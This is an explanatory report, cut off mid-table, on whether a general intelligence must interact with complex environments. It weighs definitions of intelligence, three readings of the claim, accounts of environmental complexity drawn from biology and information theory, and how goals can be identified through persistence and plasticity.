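# Must a General Intelligence Interact with Complex Environments?

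## The claim and three ways to read it

General intelligence is the ability to do many different tasks well, including unexpected ones. People have it to some degree, and many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want to build machines that have it too. Many of them hold that a system can be generally intelligent only if it interacts with complex environments. In their view, it must act, observe the results, adjust, and keep pursuing its goal when conditions change. They consider a system that excels at only one controlled problem narrow.

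A program that plays only chess always has the same board, the same six kinds of piece and the same definition of winning. Its opponents differ, but they can make only legal moves. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out that chess is largely a matter of brute-force search, since a fast machine can try enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves and pick the best.

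Suppose an AI assistant starts work on the customer-service desk of an unfamiliar company. Customers had thirty days to claim a refund until last week, when a manager cut the period to fourteen in a chat message. The shared folder still contains a draft policy of twenty-one days that nobody approved. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests AI agents in roughly this situation. The agent isn't told which rules are in force and has to work them out from documents and internal chats that mix current rules with small talk, abandoned drafts and rules that have since been replaced. Then the company changes its policies. Some customer requests now fall under new rules, some under altered rules, and others under unchanged rules, which an agent can easily break while updating the rest.

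The assistant's tools may change too. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents that work with large, changing collections of software tools. The agents struggled to stay reliable, and skills they had saved from earlier work did not consistently help them adapt.

The assistant and the chess program both interact with their surroundings. The chess program makes a move, the opponent replies, and the program's next move depends on that reply. So if the chess program is narrow and the assistant is at least a candidate for general intelligence, the reason must lie in the kind of surroundings or the kind of interaction. Much of the dispute is about which kinds matter.

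### The terms

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions that can affect what it observes next. The chess program, the assistant and even a thermostat all qualify. A program that only forecasts the weather does not, because its forecasts don't affect the readings it receives next. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) makes the same distinction in a footnote: observation can be entirely passive, but an agent has to interact to observe the effects of its own actions.

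The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it can affect or observe. It may be physical, like a kitchen, or digital, like a company's ticketing system. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) also includes abstract environments, such as a space of mathematical theorems. That is too broad for this report. If a program that only derives theorems from axioms counts as interacting with an environment, then almost any system that reasons meets the requirement, and the claim is no longer interesting.

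A *goal* is a state or outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about from many starting points and by more than one route. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), another test for AI agents, includes rebooking a disrupted train connection among its everyday requests. An assistant has the goal of getting a traveller to Lyon by evening if, when the direct train is cancelled, it tries a later one, then a different line, then a coach. It can have this goal without wanting anything in the way that people do. The cancellation is a *perturbation*, a change that the agent did not make and that would defeat the goal if the agent went on acting as before. Weinbaum and Veitas object that definitions of this type take the goal as given, whereas intelligence begins earlier, with finding the problem to solve. This is a fair objection to a complete theory of intelligence, but the claim about interaction only concerns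 what an agent needs once it has goals, wherever they came from.

*General intelligence*, stated a little more exactly, is competence across many goals and environments, including ones for which nobody prepared the system. A *narrow system* is competent only within one task or one fixed set of conditions. Narrow doesn't mean weak. A calculator beats every human at arithmetic, and, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, that does nothing by itself to show general intelligence. (AGI, for artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a machine that has it.)

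### An old claim

In 1905 Alfred Binet, who helped devise the first practical intelligence test, counted "the faculty of adapting ones self to circumstances" among the marks of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) included this line in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They picked out three recurring features: an agent interacts with an environment, it succeeds at some goal, and it adapts to different goals and environments. They built their own definition from these features and turned it into a mathematical measure.

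The features recur unevenly, though. Ten of the eighteen definitions from AI researchers contain the word "environment" or its plural, compared with six of the thirty-five from psychologists. Lewis Terman, another pioneer of intelligence testing, defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking", which a person can do without interacting with their surroundings. The collection is not a random sample, but it suggests that AI researchers emphasize environments more than psychologists do.

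Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI, gave the idea an influential form in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They described general intelligent action as behaviour that, in any real situation, suits the system's ends and is "adaptive to the demands of the environment", within some limits of speed and complexity. They also explained that chess-like tasks are a poor place to look for it, because designers can foresee every variation in a task of limited scope, which makes it hard to see whether the system itself can cope with variation. But people remember the lecture for its hypothesis about the inside of the machine, that a system for storing and manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Newell and Simon recognised general intelligence by how a system copes with its environment, but they did not claim that a machine could acquire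 it only by acting.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a more compact version in 1993: intelligence is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". In *The Subtle Structure of the Everyday Physical World*, Goertzel (2008) expressed doubts about this definition. A score for general intelligence has to average over goals and environments, and the result depends on their weights. Goertzel had also come to think that human intelligence owes most to the structure of the everyday world, such as its hierarchies and symmetries, and that a definition covering all possible environments leaves this out.

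Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, moved from defining general intelligence to saying what sort of system could have it. Such a system, they argue, needs three properties:

- It is *autonomous*: it has an agenda of its own, and it senses and acts on its surroundings to further that agenda, which affects what it will sense later.
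- It is *cognitive*: some of its processing runs apart from its immediate inputs and outputs, as planning and remembering do.
- It is *intentional*: it can connect its internal representations to the things in the world that they stand for, which philosophers discuss as the problem of symbol grounding.

Kugele and Franklin set a low bar for having an agenda of one's own. A program that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward meets it, even though engineers usually wrote the reward. Their cognitive requirement is more surprising, because meeting it doesn't depend on how much a system interacts with its environment. A thermostat constantly interacts with its room but fails the requirement, since it only reacts to the present temperature. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, passes because it generated candidate answers and weighed evidence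 for them before it responded. If Kugele and Franklin are right, interaction might be necessary for general intelligence but would be far from sufficient.

Their support for the thesis is thinner than the title suggests, and in the text they claim only that general intelligence "likely" requires the three properties. They reason mostly from human disorders. They note that people with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities and that people with weakened offline thought may become impulsive, and they conclude that a complete lack of autonomy or offline thought must be incompatible with general intelligence. But someone who has stopped taking pleasure in things can still be an excellent mathematician. And the damage to a human mind from losing a part tells us little about a machine that never had that part and does the work some other way.

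### The argument in four steps

Behind most versions of the claim there is an argument of this form:

1. General intelligence is competence across many goals and environments, including unforeseen ones.
2. Such environments are complex: they can present many different conditions that call for different actions.
3. Competence in complex environments requires adjusting action to feedback (observations that depend on what the agent has done) while keeping the goal.
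4. So a general intelligence must interact with complex environments.

Premise 1 is a definition, and people can reject it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as an AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and general knowledge. They adapt their tests from ones psychologists give people, and they deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. Environments are not part of this definition, so it doesn't use premise 1. But one of the listed skills, which they call adaptation, is a small case of premise 3, because it is the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from repeated feedback on one's own performance.

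Whether an existing system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological profile or on efficiency at learning new skills. More facts about the systems would not resolve this disagreement. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) borrows a sensible approach from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When we replace a loose everyday concept with an exact one, we should ask whether the replacement suits our purposes, because it isn't clearly right or wrong. Chen treats adaptation to an environment as one of six serious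 candidate definitions, but prefers one based on prediction and the ability to benefit from it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects the word "general" altogether, arguing that human cognition isn't general either. It proposes judging systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks. But someone who cares about adapting to new tasks can drop premise 1, start from that concern instead, and still arrive at something like premise 3.

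The argument depends mostly on Premise 3, which requires only that an agent change what it does when its environment changes. This is easy to confuse with the stronger thesis in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) that a plausible AGI must change itself when its environment changes. A thermostat switches the heating on and off as the temperature changes, but the thermostat itself stays the same. Likewise, an assistant that checks today's refund rule before every reply can keep up with a changing company without learning anything that lasts.

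There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. The premises are about competence, and one can be competent while doing nothing. A surgeon asleep at home is still able to operate. Strictly, the premises support only the conclusion that a general intelligence must be *able* to interact with complex environments. "Must interact" could mean this, or it could mean that the system must have interacted with such environments in the past, or that we must watch it interact before we believe in its abilities.

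### Constitutive, developmental, evidential

On the *constitutive* reading, interaction is part of what general intelligence is (in the weaker form just described, the ability to interact is part of it). On the *developmental* reading, a system needs interaction to acquire general intelligence. On the *evidential* reading, a system needs interaction to show that it has general intelligence.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* helps distinguish the first two readings. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. Interaction is like the baking powder on the constitutive reading and like the oven on the developmental reading. We can extend the example to the evidential reading, where interaction is like breaking the scone open. You may have to do that to find out whether the middle is done, but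 it doesn't cook the scone and isn't an ingredient. *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) draws a similar distinction between contextual, enabling and constitutive roles for interaction in how people understand one another.

Each reading can be true while the other two are false. A thermostat illustrates this for the constitutive reading. Holding a room at twenty degrees consists in interacting with the room, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. A thermostat can do this as soon as it is plugged in, without learning, and an engineer can tell from the wiring diagram that it will. If general intelligence is like that, a machine built from a complete blueprint could have it from its first day, and someone who understood the blueprint well enough could certify this before the machine was switched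 on.

People who favour the constitutive reading still have to show that interaction is more than a cause of intelligence. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse some of their colleagues of skipping this step and concluding that something outside the head is part of thinking just because it is causally connected to thinking. Defenders reply that they mean a tighter connection, a loop in which the thinker and the outside thing keep changing each other. When someone works out an idea by writing, rereading and crossing out, the page is part of such a loop, unlike the scratching noise of the pencil.

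On the developmental reading, a system must interact with a complex environment to acquire general intelligence, but not to retain it. Suppose a harbour pilot can learn the currents only by steering boats through them. After she retires, she still knows the currents and can draw them on a chart. Goertzel's 2008 essay leans towards a developmental claim about machines. He argues that the everyday world has far more structure than collections of text or photographs capture, so researchers should build systems that interact with the world itself or with very good simulations of it. He allows that a sufficiently intelligent system might infer this structure from data, but suspects that doing so would take vastly more computing. This is easier to defend than the claim that such inference is impossible, but also easier for cheaper computing to overturn.

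The evidential reading can also be true without the other two. If general intelligence is a matter of what a system knows and how well it reasons, and written records can supply both, then interaction is neither part of general intelligence nor needed to acquire it. Outsiders may still need interaction to tell whether a system has it, because a system that has memorised the answer to every published question gives the same answers as one that works them out.

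This worry is one motive for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of turn-based games on a coloured grid from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning. The player has to discover the rules and the aim by acting, and scores higher for using fewer actions. The Foundation's earlier tests used fixed puzzles. While the Foundation was testing Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model used the puzzles' code for turning numbers into colours, which the prompt had never mentioned. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that such puzzles were in the model's training data. But new fixed puzzles would also address that problem, as long as they stayed secret and differed enough from the published kind. The Foundation's better argument for an interactive test is that information in real environments "is rarely provided passively". If a system gets all the relevant information at the start of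 a test, we cannot tell whether it would have looked for that information itself.

Results from ordinary office work need the same care. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the two best averaged 65% on the group's grading scheme. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the group's standard for an employee. So high scores on standard tests do not guarantee competence in a job, which is roughly what one would expect on the evidential reading. However, Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to test designers who prefer tasks that are easy to grade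 and to developers who train their models for the test. Either practice could cause a gap even if interaction had no special importance.

The four-step argument applies most directly to the weaker form of the constitutive reading, which is about ability. The argument would need a further premise to support the developmental reading, namely that neither a record of what other agents did nor a blueprint could supply the competence that premise 3 describes. It would need a different premise to support the evidential reading, namely that neither inspecting a system nor asking it fixed questions could distinguish this competence from a good imitation.

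## What makes an environment complex

Premise 2 of the four-step argument describes a general intelligence's environments as complex, meaning that they can present many different conditions that call for different actions. People have also understood complexity in other ways, and the main alternatives give different results even in ordinary cases.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, equates complexity with heterogeneity. For him, a simple thing is the same throughout, while a complex thing has "a lot of different states or modes". Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* quotes this phrase from Godfrey-Smith's 1996 book, *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*.

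Computer scientists often measure complexity by the length of the shortest description instead. The standard version is Kolmogorov complexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of zeros and ones and then stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. The chance that any program at least twenty bits shorter than the sequence could print it is less than one in a million.

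On a third account, complexity is how hard an environment is for a particular agent, given the agent's senses, possible actions and computing power. A flight of stairs is trivial for most people but a serious obstacle for a robot on wheels. More generally, *Lifeworld Analysis* argues that agents with different senses and actions face different task environments, even if they have the same goals and are in the same place.

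Here is how the three accounts treat white noise (a screen whose pixels turn black or white at random), a Go board, a beach that an ant has to cross, and an office like the one with the changing refund rules:

| | Number of different states | Shortest description | Difficulty for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Enormous | About as long as the noise itself | Nothing to get better at |
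| Go board | Enormous | Short: the rules | Very hard to play well |
| Beach | Enormous | Long | Easy for an ant going home |
| Office | Enormous | Long | Hard, but less so with good access to records |

The number of states alone is a poor measure of an environment's complexity. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so it has at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. A screen of random static with a million black-or-white pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible arrangements, so by this measure it would be far more complex than Go.

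### Noise and Go

Suppose a pixel takes one of two colours at random, with equal probability, and an agent scores a point whenever it guesses the next colour. Earlier colours carry no information about later ones, so the agent will be right half the time whatever it does. Now suppose the agent sees the colour first and has to press a matching button. It can get a perfect score with a two-line rule. The noise is as varied as possible in both versions, but a clever agent has no advantage over a stupid one in either.

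*When unreliable cues are good enough* (2013) describes bet hedging, one way organisms cope with conditions they cannot predict. A lineage may do better in the long run if its members vary at random. For example, a plant whose seeds sprout in different years won't lose all of them to a single drought. But the seeds vary in the same way whatever the weather, so this variation isn't a response to it.

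Description length does even worse with noise than counting states, since it puts noise at the very top. Finzi and colleagues solve this by splitting the description into two parts. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to possible data X and run within a time limit T, and they pick the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. It measures the structure that an observer with that much computing time can find in the data, and Finzi and colleagues call it epiplexity. The second term is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program, and it measures what still looks random. For white noise, the best program treats every sequence as equally likely. This program is very short, so the noise has almost no epiplexity and a lot of randomness. Alternating zeros and ones have little of either. An office has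 a lot of both, because its randomly generated passwords and file names add randomness, and its policies, which refer to one another, add structure.

The time limit matters a lot for Go. With unlimited computing power, a player could work out perfect play from the rules alone, but real players can't. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the rules of its games and from playing against itself, without studying human games, and the result was a large neural network with superhuman skill. Finzi and colleagues think it absurd to conclude that AlphaZero learned next to nothing because the rules are short. They also discuss pseudorandom numbers, which a short program generates from a secret key. They prove that, to any observer with a reasonable time limit and no key, these numbers have nearly maximum randomness and almost no structure, even though an observer with the key can reproduce every digit.

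How complex an environment is for a creature depends on its senses as well as its computing power. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, simulated creatures evolved to tell falling blocks apart. With two working sensors, they could do this from a single glance. When the experimenters disabled one sensor, the creatures had to remember a sequence of inputs to do the same task. Seth describes robots that had to distinguish triangles from squares, a problem that became trivial once they had evolved sensors in suitable positions.

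Even epiplexity doesn't account for what an agent is trying to do. The office wallpaper, for example, may have an intricate pattern that doesn't affect any refund. This is a good reason to prefer the definition in premise 2, which counts only the conditions that call for different actions, and so depends on the agent's goals and abilities. By that definition, the office is very complex, while white noise usually has no complexity.

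Go and chess are both enormously complex in the sense that a good player needs different moves in different positions. So if the chess program from the start of this report is narrow, it isn't because its environment is simple. The game's rules and goal never change, and the program can do nothing else. Anyone who wants to use the claim about interaction to separate general systems from narrow ones will have to consider something like these limits as well as complexity.

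### Simon's ant

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, Newell's co-author, describes an ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It takes a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. Simon imagines showing a drawing of the path to a friend, who might take it for the track of an expert skier or of a boat sailing upwind among shoals. The path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon attributes its complexity to the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with obstacles as it reaches them. A machine of the same size with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it can't climb, might leave much the same track.

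The sand and stones on a beach can be arranged in countless ways, but only a few conditions call for different actions from this ant: clear ground, a steep slope or an obstacle. Its path looks complicated because it applies the same few rules hundreds of times. Simon notes that the ant is easy to trap in long detours because it hardly looks ahead. If its goal were to find the shortest way home, the same beach would be much more complex. The ant would need to know about obstacles it had not yet reached, and many more details of the beach would affect what it should do next.

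Simon then suggests that people are like the ant: "A man, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple." He limits this claim to thinking and treats a person's memory as part of the environment, which makes the claim more plausible but much less surprising. Almost everything that distinguishes a doctor from a first-year medical student is in the doctor's memory, and what remains may well be simple. If the environment is instead what lies outside the agent, memory is part of the agent, and someone who has learned a great deal is a complex agent.

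The ant example shows that complicated behaviour in complicated surroundings is weak evidence of anything complicated inside, but it leaves open whether complicated surroundings sometimes produce complicated minds.

### The environmental complexity thesis

*Naturalism and teleology*, the first chapter of Godfrey-Smith's book (1996), sets out his environmental complexity thesis that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. He uses "function" to mean the effect that explains why a thing exists, usually through natural selection. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. He uses "cognition" to mean, roughly, a set of capacities that includes perception, memory and decision-making.

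Seth stresses that the thesis makes complexity necessary but not sufficient for cognition to evolve. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), Turner, Morgan and Griffiths give the example of a poisonous animal. Its poison protects it whether or not predators are around, so it can survive in a changeable world without being able to detect them.

Godfrey-Smith gives two conditions for cognition to be useful. The first is *relevant variation*, which means that things affecting the organism's well-being must vary. The second is *reliable cues*, which means that those things, which may be distant or hidden, must have stable links to something the organism can sense. For example, if a fish that eats water fleas gives off a smell, a flea that detects the smell can learn about the fish before meeting it. Godfrey-Smith found this mixture of stability and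 change in the work of the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that uncertainty gives us a reason to look for regularities.

A cave where nothing changes lacks relevant variation, so cognition would be pointless there. White noise lacks reliable cues, so even an agent whose score depends on the next pixel can't predict it. The office has both relevant variation and reliable cues. Its refund rules change and matter, and a manager's announcement usually matches the current rule, though an abandoned draft doesn't.

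Some evidence from animals supports the thesis. Mettke-Hofmann (2014), in *Cognitive ecology*, reviews research on how animals' surroundings relate to their mental abilities, and finds that variable environments generally favour exploration, learning and innovation. But variable environments don't always favour flexibility.

### When flexibility pays

Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Adaptive plasticity*, asks when an organism should act on imperfect information and when it should behave the same way regardless. Suppose a pond animal does best by feeding in the open on days without fish (state A) and hiding on days with fish (state B). State A occurs 80% of the time. The right response earns 10 units of energy and the wrong one earns nothing.

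- An animal that always feeds earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.
- An animal that follows a smell that is right 90% of the time, in either state, earns 9, minus the cost of smelling.
- An animal that follows a smell that is right only 75% of the time earns 7.5, even if smelling is free.

So the animal with the 75% cue would be better off with no sense of smell. Compared with always feeding, following this cue gains an average of 1.5 units from hiding when there are fish and loses an average of 2 from hiding when there aren't. Fish are so rare that, even when the animal smells them, there is a 57% chance that there are none. With the 90% cue, the gain is 1.8 units, the loss is 0.8, and the chance that there are no fish when the animal smells them falls to 31%.

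More generally, let p be the probability of the more common state, r the reliability of the cue, V the value of a right response and c the loss from using the cue. Always responding to the more common state yields pV, and following the cue yields rV − c. Flexibility is better when r is greater than p + c/V. If the loss from smelling is half a unit, the cue in the example has to be more than 85% reliable.

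This assumes that the two states matter equally. If hiding from fish is worth 50, because it saves the animal's life, always feeding still earns 8, and always hiding earns 10. Following the poor cue earns 0.75 × 8 + 0.75 × 10 = 13.5, so the same unreliable sense of smell is now well worth having.

In the basic model, flexibility carries no penalty of its own and the organism has to use the cue it is given. Godfrey-Smith drops both assumptions in the next chapter, *The signal detection model* (1996), and asks what the best available cue would be. The penalty can be substantial. According to Turner and colleagues, a blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy. Drawing on earlier theory, Draghi predicts that hedging will do better than flexible response when flexibility carries a large penalty, when the organism responds too slowly, or when its cues are unreliable.

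According to premise 3, competence in complex environments requires adjusting to feedback. But an office assistant that believed every message about refunds, including jokes and abandoned drafts, might make more mistakes than one that kept following last month's policy. Feedback helps only if it is reliable enough, given how often conditions change and how much harm a mistake does. Premise 3 therefore requires environments that supply reliable cues, or agents that can find them. Most offices probably meet this condition, but an environment can be complex without meeting it.

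### Complexity and regularity

Turner and colleagues develop this calculation into a model of how cognition could begin. They imagine jellyfish that can't detect predators, so they protect themselves by always swimming briskly. Occasionally a mutant appears with a crude sense of touch and flees only when it feels something strongly enough. The mutant saves energy when there are no predators, but it sometimes misses one, and its sensor uses energy. Turner and colleagues ask when the mutant's descendants would take over.

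Unlike the others, their measure of complexity compares the harm from fleeing needlessly with the harm from missing a predator. They weight each harm by how often the mistake could happen, then divide the smaller result by the larger. The ratio is close to 1 when both mistakes matter about equally and close to 0 when only one matters. The pond has two states in both versions, but its complexity is 0.25 in the first (2 divided by 8) and 0.8 in the second (8 divided by 10).

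Higher complexity makes it easier for the mutants to take over, as the environmental complexity thesis would suggest. But they can also succeed in fairly regular environments if they have the right bias. For example, where predators are deadly, a jellyfish with a poor sense of touch can do well by fleeing at the slightest contact, because nearly all of its many mistakes do it little harm.

More surprisingly, making an environment less complex could produce more cognition or none, depending on the population's history. In one calculation, predators became deadlier, and complexity fell from 0.86 to 0.43. Populations that already had good senses evolved better ones, because mistakes had become more harmful. Populations with poor senses lost out to jellyfish that ignored information.

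This is a mathematical model with a single kind of decision and no learning, so we can't infer from it how often either outcome occurs in nature. But it counts against a simple rule that cognition increases with complexity.

### Objections to the thesis

Some critics doubt that cognition evolved for this purpose. The works cited in Sober's *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?* (1997) suggest two reasons for doubt. One is Motoo Kimura's neutral theory of evolution, on which many genetic changes spread by chance. If cognition had spread that way, it would have no function in Godfrey-Smith's sense. *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life* (2017) describes a similar argument by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Nothing much simpler than a bacterium can survive, so random change would produce some more complex organisms even if natural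 selection never favoured complexity. This may explain why complex organisms exist, but it is less convincing for eyes and brains, which use so much energy that they would probably disappear if they didn't benefit the organism.

Sober also cites Nicholas Humphrey's work on the social function of intellect. A review of Godfrey-Smith's book in *Times Higher Education* similarly objects that primate minds evolved to handle the social world, not environmental complexity. But for any one monkey, the other monkeys are a part of the environment that varies, matters, and gives off cues. The reviewer even calls social problems "infinitely more complex", which suggests that they fit the thesis. However, the more defenders count as environmental complexity, the less the thesis tells us about what kind of environment to look for.

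Seth objects that the word "cognition" blurs the difference between behaviour and the mechanism that produces it. Natural selection acts directly on behaviour, and on mechanisms only through the behaviour they produce. Simon's ant shows how much the two can differ, and so does a mother duck. An observer sees her doing many things for her ducklings and calls them all parenting, but Konrad Lorenz found that quite different stimuli trigger them, and nothing inside the duck need correspond to parenting as a whole. It is therefore a mistake to infer that an animal must have a psychological mechanism because its environment is complex enough, as Seth accuses the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro of doing.

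Seth wants to repair the thesis. In his version, environmental variability helps to explain complex behaviour, complex mechanisms, or both, and researchers can use simulations to find out which. In one of his own experiments, simulated robots had to find their way home. Those with reliable sensors evolved to use one kind of sensor, while those with noisy sensors evolved to combine several. (Seth connects all this to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, that only varied responses can keep outcomes steady under varied disturbances.)

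Another criticism is that the thesis takes too much about the organism for granted. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017), in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, point out that an animal's cells have to work together as a single body before the animal can respond to predators or trees. For example, an animal with a balloon-like body can squirt out water only if thousands of connected cells contract together while the opening stays under control. They argue that early nervous systems may have evolved to coordinate this sort of movement, and that the ability to sense large objects developed from it. If so, complexity inside the body explains the first steps in the evolution of nervous systems better than complexity outside it.

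Keijzer and Arnellos regard their view as consistent with the thesis, though they think the thesis has less to explain. Godfrey-Smith had already conceded that organisms help determine which features of the world are relevant to them. He bet that those features would then explain other things about the organisms. That bet seems reasonable for a water flea that can already swim and smell, but riskier when the question is how swimming and smelling originated.

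Organisms also change their surroundings, and *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments* (Bedau, 1996) argues that Godfrey-Smith underestimates how much. It describes a simulated world in which agents can only move and eat. The food never runs out, and the agents can't sense one another. But only one agent can occupy each site, so whenever an agent moves, it changes where its neighbours can go, which then affects where it can go itself. The calculation about flexible response leaves this out because it treats the environment as fixed and each organism as alone in it. This is a serious limitation when the calculation is applied to offices. If an assistant starts approving refunds more generously, customers may ask for more of them, and last month's proportions will no longer hold.

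### From organisms to machines

None of these objections refutes the thesis, and a modest form of it is quite plausible. But that form is much weaker than the claim that a general intelligence must interact with complex environments.

The thesis is about cognition, which can be very basic. Turner and colleagues define cognition so broadly that a sponge has it if it detects water currents and releases waste when they are strong. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) applies the thesis to bacteria. Even if complex environments explain why sponges and bacteria respond to their surroundings, they might not explain general intelligence, which might need a particular kind of complexity or something else.

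The thesis is also about why cognition evolved, so it concerns the history of a species more than the life of an individual. In the jellyfish model, no animal learns. Each inherits its sensors and its readiness to flee, and could use them correctly the first time it met a predator. Even if its ancestors' environments had to be complex, the individual might not need any experience of its own. The thesis therefore gives little support to the developmental reading of the claim, on which a system must itself interact with complex environments to acquire general intelligence.

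Evolutionary reasoning applies even less directly to machines, because engineers can build things for reasons unrelated to natural selection. They could copy a mechanism that took millions of years to evolve, or train a system on records left by other agents. To extend the reasoning to machines, one would have to show that training works like natural selection in the relevant way and that no other method would work. The *big world hypothesis*, that the world will always be far too large for an agent to capture fully, is one attempt to supply part of that argument.

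A few researchers have begun to test the idea on artificial agents. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) takes the comparison with animals as its model and proposes that more complex environments should lead agents to develop richer structures of the kinds associated with consciousness, such as signals that refer to the agent's own state. This hypothesis is about consciousness and may not hold for intelligence. In the experiment, two agents exchanged messages made from seven symbols over ten steps, which was enough to produce three structures that the paper treats as preconditions for consciousness. A result from such a small environment can't show that larger ones produce more, and if anything, it suggests that some of the first steps need very little complexity.

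## Keeping a goal when conditions change

According to premise 3 of the four-step argument, competence in complex environments requires an agent to change its actions while keeping its goal. To check whether a system does this, we first need a way to tell what its goal is.

### Persistence and plasticity

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that scientists could speak of purpose even in machines. They meant behaviour that a system corrects according to its remaining distance from its goal, as a torpedo does when it homes in on the sound of a ship. Their work helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Their account of purpose has difficulty with searches for things that don't exist, since an explorer looking for a city of gold has a goal but gets no signal from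 it.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later described goal-directed systems by two marks that avoid this difficulty. A system shows *persistence* if it makes up for disturbances and keeps heading for its goal, and *plasticity* if it can reach the goal from different starting points and by different routes. Daniel McShea, a biologist and philosopher, kept both marks in *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012) and argued that a system has them because it moves inside a larger structure that guides it without fixing every step. A bacterium swimming towards food often heads the wrong way, but chemicals from the food have spread through the water and can still guide it wherever it strays.

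Nagel required the disturbance and the correction to be independent of each other, because he wanted to exclude cases like a ball in a bowl. The ball seems to have both marks, since it rolls back when pushed up one side and ends up at the bottom wherever it is released. But lifting the ball up the side creates the force that brings it back, so the two aren't independent. A heated room meets the requirement, because an electrician could disconnect the heater and the room would still get cold, or could wire the thermostat backwards so that cold switched the heater off.

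The ball also has very little plasticity. If you stick a lump of putty in its path, it stops there. A thermostat does slightly better, since it runs the heater for longer when someone opens a window. But if the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps signaling it to turn on and has no other way to keep the room warm, such as closing the window or lighting a fire.

Suppose a woman driving to her sister's house finds the road closed. She can take another road, park and walk, or ask her sister to meet her at a café. The café will work only if her goal was to see her sister rather than to reach the house, and we may not know which it was until the road closes. Because several goals can fit the same undisturbed drive, disturbances can help an observer tell which one she has.

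Under the earlier definition, the ball has no goal, because it isn't an agent and has only one route from each starting point. The thermostat barely meets the definition, and the driver easily meets it.

### Goals and observers

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. To explain how we can tell whether something has a goal, the AI researcher Rich Sutton drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, whether a system has a goal depends partly on its relation to an observer. A system is goal-seeking if understanding it by its outcomes is more useful than understanding it by its mechanisms. It is more useful for someone living in a house to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, and for a technician repairing it to think about its wiring.

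This seems to make goals depend on ignorance. The thermostat is the same device whether the resident or the technician is looking at it. An observer who could track every cell in the driver's brain might predict her route without mentioning her sister, but it would be odd to conclude that the driver wasn't going to see her sister. Dennett replied to this sort of objection that such an observer would miss a real pattern. In this case, the pattern is that many physically different journeys would have ended with the sisters together.

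The reply is good, but it makes much of the goal a property of the system again. How useful it is to talk about the thermostat's goal depends on who is asking, but anyone can open a window and check whether the room returns to twenty degrees. The claim about interaction needs only facts like this, which don't depend on the observer. We can learn little from them about the mechanism, however. Seth points out that, even for Dennett, treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires doesn't imply that it works by means of them.

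### Ashby's law of requisite variety

According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, an agent needs varied responses to keep an outcome steady under varied disturbances. The law gives a minimum for how many different things the agent must be able to do.

A dial has nine positions in a circle. After a disturbance moves the dial to one of these positions, an agent that can see the position may leave the dial there or turn it forward by three or six places.

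| Dial after the disturbance | Leave it | Turn by 3 | Turn by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
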